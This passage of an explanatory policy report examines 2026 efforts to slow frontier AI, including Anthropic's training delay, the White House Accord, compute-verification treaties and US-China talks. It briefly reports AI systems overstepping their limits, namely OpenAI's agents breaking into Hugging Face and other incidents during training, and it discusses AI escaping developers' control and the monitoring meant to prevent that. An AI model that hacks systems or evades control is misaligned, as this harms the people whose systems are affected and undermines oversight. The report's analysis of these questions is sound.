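Delaying a training run does not stop most of the research behind it. During the delay, researchers continue to find better training methods with the models they have, and the company keeps acquiring chips. The run can use these improvements when it starts, so the January model should be better than the November model would have been. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls the accumulated improvements an "algorithmic overhang".

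The growth in computing power alone recovers some of the lost time. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that computing power grows by about 180 per cent a year, which multiplies it by 2.8. Over six weeks it grows by

2.8^(42/365) ≈ 1.13

or about 13 per cent. If a run would have taken 90 days in November, the same run would take about 80 days in January on the larger supply of chips. That recovers 10 of the 42 days before counting any better methods.

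What the company does lose is some help with its research. For a while, its researchers have to work with the old model when they would otherwise have had the new one. Roughly,

days lost = days without the new model × share of research speed lost

A loss of two to three days out of 42 corresponds to research running about 5 to 7 per cent more slowly.

This also affects how much Anthropic loses by delaying. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", but if Lifland is right, Anthropic gives up only a few days of technical progress. Its commercial loss could be larger, because customers may have to wait longer for the next model. Such a small loss of technical progress would make the delay a weak way to slow AI, but also easier to accept for a company worried about its rivals.

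The 14-day wait slows progress more because it recurs with every new model and affects AI's role in building its successors. Amodei compared it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 25 per cent faster than the old one. During the wait they work at 80 per cent of the speed the new model would allow, so they lose 2.8 days. The loss increases as AI does more of the research and progress speeds up, because a model that is two weeks old is then further behind the newest one.

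Häggström made a simpler calculation. He supposed that AI would be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude, so six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. He assumed, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happened during the waits. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half as large because they count the research that continues during the waits with the best model already in use.

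### What the estimates assume

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, which assumes that AI progress does not affect how fast computing power grows. The model also assumes that AI quickly acquires "research taste", meaning good judgement about which experiments to run.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much this second assumption matters. In his version, AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value, because such judgements are hard to check. This change alone moves the date at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. That 20-month difference is several times as large as any delay in the table. It is not obvious what it does to the value of a waiting period. A slower transition would include more waits, but each would cost less time if AI contributed less to research.

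The results also depend on which models count. A developer could divide a large improvement into many small steps and argue that none of them advanced the frontier. annawang suggests a stricter rule. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version's weights with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule without waiting for a law.

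Measuring a delay in days also ignores how people use the time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research, with the largest share early on. In the model, this lowered the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the initial danger was smaller, without delaying capabilities. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point.

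The 75 per cent figure is again an assumption, and the model concerns chips rather than people. Even so, the result suggests that moving more than 100 skilled employees to safety work could matter more than the two or three days gained from the training delay.

### Calls for a longer stop

Lifland welcomed the waiting period, partly because companies would get practice at slowing down. But he thinks making AI safe will take far more time than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as the race with China allowed. Amodei thinks "the right choices" can make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. They disagree mainly about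 how hard alignment is, and calculating lead times cannot resolve that disagreement.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85. He particularly objects that Amodei wants a 60- to 90-day wait for everyone but will not adopt it alone. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay it.

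RogerDearnaley replies that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones win the race. On his figures of 80 and 60 per cent, stopping alone would be a bad choice. But this depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals. By the same reasoning, a company that expected its rivals to be equally safe would lose nothing by stopping.

Since a stop by Anthropic alone might gain very little time, Häggström's case depends largely on how governments, the public and other companies would respond. Supporters call this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and no frontier developer has tried it. Shutting down a leading company's most valuable work would attract more attention than a six-week delay. The company might persuade others to stop, or it might lose its influence.

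### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check Anthropic's training methods and safety practices as well as its finished models. METR, SecureBio and Accenture have since begun this work. Such evaluators could help a rival trust that a delay was real, because they could compare Anthropic's promises with its actions.

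In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) doubts that the arrangement can work without legal force. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to. He expects Anthropic's evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron. He argues that if the evaluators earn far less than the staff around them, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic.

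METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold for automated research shows that an outside evaluator can challenge the company's conclusions. But METR could not make Anthropic act on its findings. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. That would address Karpf's complaint about legal force, but the evaluators would still need independent funding.

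Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. The November measures weaken this argument because they impose costs on the company. Karpf's other objection, that Anthropic can revise the proposals when they become inconvenient, still applies because Anthropic alone decides how long its voluntary measures last.

### Rivals and investors

Rivals quickly agreed with Amodei in principle. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four largest American developers endorsed slower development within nine hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the "direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

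The November delay drew a more guarded response. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that within hours, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay calling for shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. These proposals would not slow OpenAI's next training run. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and praised competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent gains.

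Anthropic had more to lose with investors than OpenAI had during its pauses, because Anthropic's shares now traded publicly. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company went public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay the listing.

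Anthropic's shares had briefly fallen below their offer price of $83 in the week before the announcement. On the morning of 30 November they rose about 8 per cent to $98.85, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster. They may have thought it would cost little, or that stricter rules for the whole industry would help Anthropic, or they may have been reacting to other news. Anthropic had also collected its $81 billion before announcing the delay, so a slower schedule could not make that money harder to raise.

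## Attempts to slow down together: the 2026 employee statement, the White House Accord and talks with China

Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses applied only to the companies that announced them. The best-known early attempt to get every developer to pause together was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to include "all key actors", and asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly.

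No company paused, and the letter included no way to check whether competitors had. Sam Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about what to pause. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed a six-month pause because he thought it would simply benefit China. Elon Musk signed the letter, but he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier that month.

### The June essay and the July statement

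Anthropic returned to the idea in June 2026 with *When AI builds itself*, its essay on recursive self-improvement. According to the summary in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude already wrote most of the new code in its codebase. It also argued that if AI development kept accelerating, the world had no tools to pace it deliberately. Anthropic preferred a joint slowdown that each developer could verify, because a pause by one company would let the others catch up.

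Employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, about a week after it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The 1,386 people who eventually signed it asked only that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the option to buy time but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

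The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who helped found OpenAI and now work at smaller competitors, also signed. Schulman said the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. Such knowledge is valuable in a stag hunt, where a developer holds back only if it expects the others to. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government became involved.

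Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, said in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he would use the extra time to develop better ways to understand models' inner workings, give independent auditors plenty of practice, strengthen control systems and prepare for biological attacks. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40 per cent, though he called his numbers very approximate.

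The statement warned about competitive pressure, and Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz also quotes, disagrees that this makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is now so great that stopping alone is rational, and that if one laboratory stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. He accepts that his conclusion depends on the level of danger. In August, Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving, but he was much less confident in his own view than he had been two weeks earlier.

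### The White House Accord

Two months after the statement, the US government brought the main American developers together for a different purpose. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call AI "super intelligence", so the accord's name refers to AI in general.

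The Accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that its models do not hack other systems.
2. **An internal review team.** A team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
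3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses the controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The first layer covers training, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents involved models that customers could not yet use. But the auditor's report goes to the company's own board, not to rivals.

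The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the Accord creates no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The Federal Trade Commission could still use existing law to bring a complaint against a company that deceived customers by breaking its public promise, but that would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a safety audit.

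The Accord also does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, so Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both may be right, since a company can run good audits without slowing down.

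### Competition law

If the companies agreed at one of their regular meetings to limit how fast they develop AI, American competition law would be an immediate problem because, as Felstead explains, the agreement would look like a limit on output. Good intentions would not necessarily protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and only Congress could make an exception.

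Public offers to hold back if rivals do the same carry some legal risk too. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons, with inviting a competitor to collude, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to set out terms for ending a price war. Valassis settled. A conditional safety promise is much easier to defend than an offer to raise prices, but companies' lawyers still have reason to keep such promises vague, which makes them harder for rivals to rely on.

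American courts generally protect companies that lobby the government together, even for laws that would reduce competition. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the government for help, which is legally safer than agreeing on a slowdown among themselves. If Congress then imposed the same limit on every developer's pace, the companies would be obeying a law and would not need a pact.

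Samuel Hammond, a policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, proposes a faster route through section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors that serve national defence and protects participants from some antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment during the pandemic. Hammond would create an industry consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions. The consortium would share safety practices, pay for independent evaluations, monitor the internal use of models and enforce a protocol for coordinated delays.

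Hammond's consortium would need no new law, but an administration would have to be willing to sponsor it. The largest companies could also use it to set rules that suit them. Having a government official at each meeting and limiting the exemption to safety would reduce that risk. The law makes a private agreement difficult, but it leaves a government that wants a slowdown several ways to arrange one.

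### Checking that a developer has slowed down

Some parts of a slowdown would be fairly easy to check because they involve physical things. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and come from very few manufacturers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a draft treaty that relies on this. It would limit the number of operations in a training run, track AI chips and verify what their owners use them for.

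The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 66 times as many and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 almost six times as many, so the limit is well below the models of 2025 and 2026. It also places clusters of chips under monitoring if they have more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A short calculation shows why the second limit has to be so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching the training limit therefore takes

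10²⁴ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A thousand chips could do this in about a month, in a building that nobody would notice from a satellite. Sixteen chips would take five years. Inspectors who watched only the giant data centres could miss a forbidden run, so they would have to know where most of the chips are.

A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what once took nine times as much computation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such advances could make their agreement less effective, so they would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing this ban would be much more intrusive than counting chips, because a researcher can have a useful idea anywhere and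 test it on a small model.

American companies would also have to make their internal progress visible. The *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), a proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report confidentially to the federal government every quarter on how far they have automated AI research. They would have to report any material change within four business days, the same deadline listed American companies have for disclosing major news to investors.

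The four-day rule is the more important part for pacing, because a different American company can take the lead within a quarter. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint lasts only if cheating is detected quickly enough, and fast reporting would help detect it sooner.

Because the reports are confidential, the government would learn what each company was doing, but rivals would not. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets and avoid helping anyone catch up. The government could announce whether every company was complying. According to experts whom Nolan cites, the companies want a neutral check, backed by the government and applied to all of them at once. Such a check would not reassure China, which has no reason to accept the American government's word about American companies. A joint slowdown between the two countries would need inspectors whom both trusted, or monitoring equipment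 that both had examined.

### Developers outside an agreement

An agreement to slow down gains only as much time as the nearest company outside it needs to catch up. The White House Accord leaves out some American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the start-ups that Sutskever and Schulman now work for. If the signatories slowed down, staff and investors could move to a company that had not signed. A federal law covering all American developers could close this gap fairly easily.

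Foreign developers are a harder problem. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up. On that estimate, a halt by every American company would gain roughly a year at most. Hammond acknowledges that his consortium leaves "the China question" until companies at home have solved their own collective problem.

An international agreement could work without every country joining. Few countries can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them, so a coalition of those countries could deny chips to outsiders and offer members supervised access to computing power. These measures would work well against a small country or a start-up. They would be less effective against China, which has its own chip industry and developers already close to the frontier, so a slowdown lasting years probably needs China's consent.

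### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, according to the White House's written summary, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. By summer 2026 the two countries' broader approaches to AI governance were moving apart (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

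After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue between the two governments on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Within days, The Star reported that Trump had turned down appeals for closer cooperation (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). The administration was apparently willing to discuss incidents with China, but not to make its own pace depend on China's.

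The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

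None of the reported commitments limits training, research or the speed of progress. The most specific one, on military decisions, is known only from an American official's description, so each government can interpret it as it likes or deny having made it. The 1958 nuclear test moratorium also consisted of separate promises instead of a treaty, but each government stated its promise publicly, and the others could detect most violations.

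The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI system built in one country attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they had been negotiating about nuclear tests for years, while the United States and China have not begun to negotiate about the pace of AI.

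### Four views of what to do next

People who disagree about slowing down often agree on the size of the American lead, and differ more over what the United States could achieve with it.

| View | First step | What its supporters have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down at home | Limit American developers while they stay ahead | A few months are enough, or will lead to more |
| Pause, then negotiate | Stop frontier research and seek a treaty | China will agree before it catches up |
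| Ban superintelligence | Pass a law against building it | Legislators can define it, and other countries will follow |
| Do not slow down | Let companies regulate themselves | Companies can handle the danger at full speed, or losing the race would be worse |

Amodei's plan for legal limits in democratic countries and Hammond's consortium are both proposals for slowing down at home. Many supporters have a mild slowdown in mind. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000.

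The United States can begin a domestic slowdown without China's agreement. This kind of slowdown also keeps the United States ahead, which matters to anyone who fears an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI. But the country can use up its lead only once. If alignment takes several years to solve, a slowdown of a few months leaves most of the problem unsolved unless it leads to an international agreement.

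Of the domestic measures the AI Futures Project has set out, Mowshowitz is most interested in requiring safety cases. A company with good safeguards could then move faster than one without them, so safety work would help a company get ahead. Mowshowitz admits that this is harder to implement than a simple rule, because someone has to judge each case and regulators know far less about the models than the companies do.

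Lifland proposes that the United States pause immediately and then negotiate. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts the dangerous kinds of AI development while people continue to use existing systems. In the longer 2025 version of their proposal, they argue that models' documented misbehaviour shows that today's training methods do not produce AI that people could trust with the power to overthrow them.

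Under Lifland's plan, China could keep the Americans talking while it caught up. The nuclear test-ban negotiations took almost five years, far longer than the year or so that an American halt might allow for talks. But the test moratorium began ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer, because both sides stopped testing before they had agreed on inspections. The plan risks much of the American lead, but Lifland would resume research if the talks failed.

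Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Some campaigners are trying to create that will. In October, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, asking them to pause because they had promised to. He quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its safety procedures fell behind, and similar promises that Meta and OpenAI made in 2025. Anthropic had dropped its general promise that February. OpenAI had just treated Astra as possibly "critical" and restricted it, as Mowshowitz points out, but had no interest in a long pause.

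Sanders had warned the companies that the Senate would act if they did not. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. A law of this kind would solve the problems with competition law and bind American companies that stay outside a voluntary pact, so no company would have to worry that domestic rivals might continue.

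The definition is harder to write because legislators want to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it, so they have to describe the systems that come just before it. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems already in use. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That would be a clearer target, although the dispute between METR and Anthropic shows how hard it is to say when AI has taken over AI research. An American ban also would not bind China, so its supporters would still need a treaty or have to hope that other countries copy the law.

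Opponents of a slowdown usually cite China first. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance in it and the West does not. Like the companies' version, this argument is strong only against a pause long enough for China to catch up, and it is much weaker against a verified slowdown that includes China.

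The second reason is that delay has victims. Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could cure diseases and prevent accidents. How much weight this deserves depends on the danger. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for *T* years, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A delay of *D* years is then worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about

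*D* ÷ *T*

If the benefits are counted over 50 years, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least 2 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should oppose the delay, while someone who accepts Thomas's estimate of 40 per cent would support it even if it reduced the risk only slightly. The formula leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do beyond the lost benefits, and including that harm would strengthen the case for delay.

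Opponents also suspect that the leading companies want protection from competition. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jensen Huang said in June 2025 that Amodei seemed to think AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Huang wanted developers to work in the open: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups.

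This concern is reasonable, because expensive audits are a greater burden for a small company than for Google. Regulators could reduce the problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the largest models. The suspicion of self-interest applies to both sides, and it isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing, and Andreessen and Horowitz invest in AI start-ups, so they would lose money in a slowdown.

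Huang took a softer line at the signing of the White House Accord, where he said "safety is how trust is earned". This view is compatible with supporting audits while opposing any limit on the speed of development. The Accord is this camp's current policy and a test of its position. If the companies' own controls prevent further incidents like those of July and September 2026, the case for a legal speed limit becomes weaker.

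Mowshowitz thinks much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. Opponents of the July statement and most of its signatories want AI to progress quickly by historical standards, but those signatories expect far faster progress if nobody intervenes. Hammond, for example, thinks fully automated AI research could produce in a day the kind of improvement that used to take three to six months. Someone who does not expect this has much less reason to build a way to prevent it.

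### The odds of a long delay

The most systematic estimate of whether any of these efforts will succeed comes from a panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre. They considered whether deliberate pacing, through voluntary restraint or government action, would delay the arrival of AI systems at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They put the chance of a delay of a year or more at 19 per cent, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* (December 2026).

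Shorter delays are much more likely. Some of the forecasters thought that existing safety measures might already have caused a month's delay. Oscar calculates from the pooled forecast an average delay of about eight months and a median of about four. The average is higher because of a small chance of a very long delay. Adding these delays to the AI Futures Project's forecasts makes the median arrival date seven to nine months later. Oscar assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, but doubts this because governments have more time to act if progress is slow.

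The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay caused by pacing would reach two years ranged from 17 to 80 per cent. Multiplying these estimates by the pooled 19 per cent chance of a one-year delay gives a chance of about 3 to 15 per cent for a two-year delay, the top of Amodei's "extra year or two". The forecasters disagreed mainly because they had different views on how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and on how likely the two countries were to reach a deal.

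They also disagreed over whether the US government would impose a delay of at least one month. Four put the chance at 25 to 30 per cent and four at 55 to 70 per cent. The four who gave lower odds tended to expect powerful AI sooner, which would leave the government less time to act and make a mandatory delay less likely.

According to the panel, a long delay would probably need government action, which would be more likely after AI had caused a catastrophe. State governments are more likely than the federal government to attempt a delay, but less able to cause a major one. Slowing AI at the federal level needs the president's support or a two-thirds majority in both chambers of Congress, and Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves.
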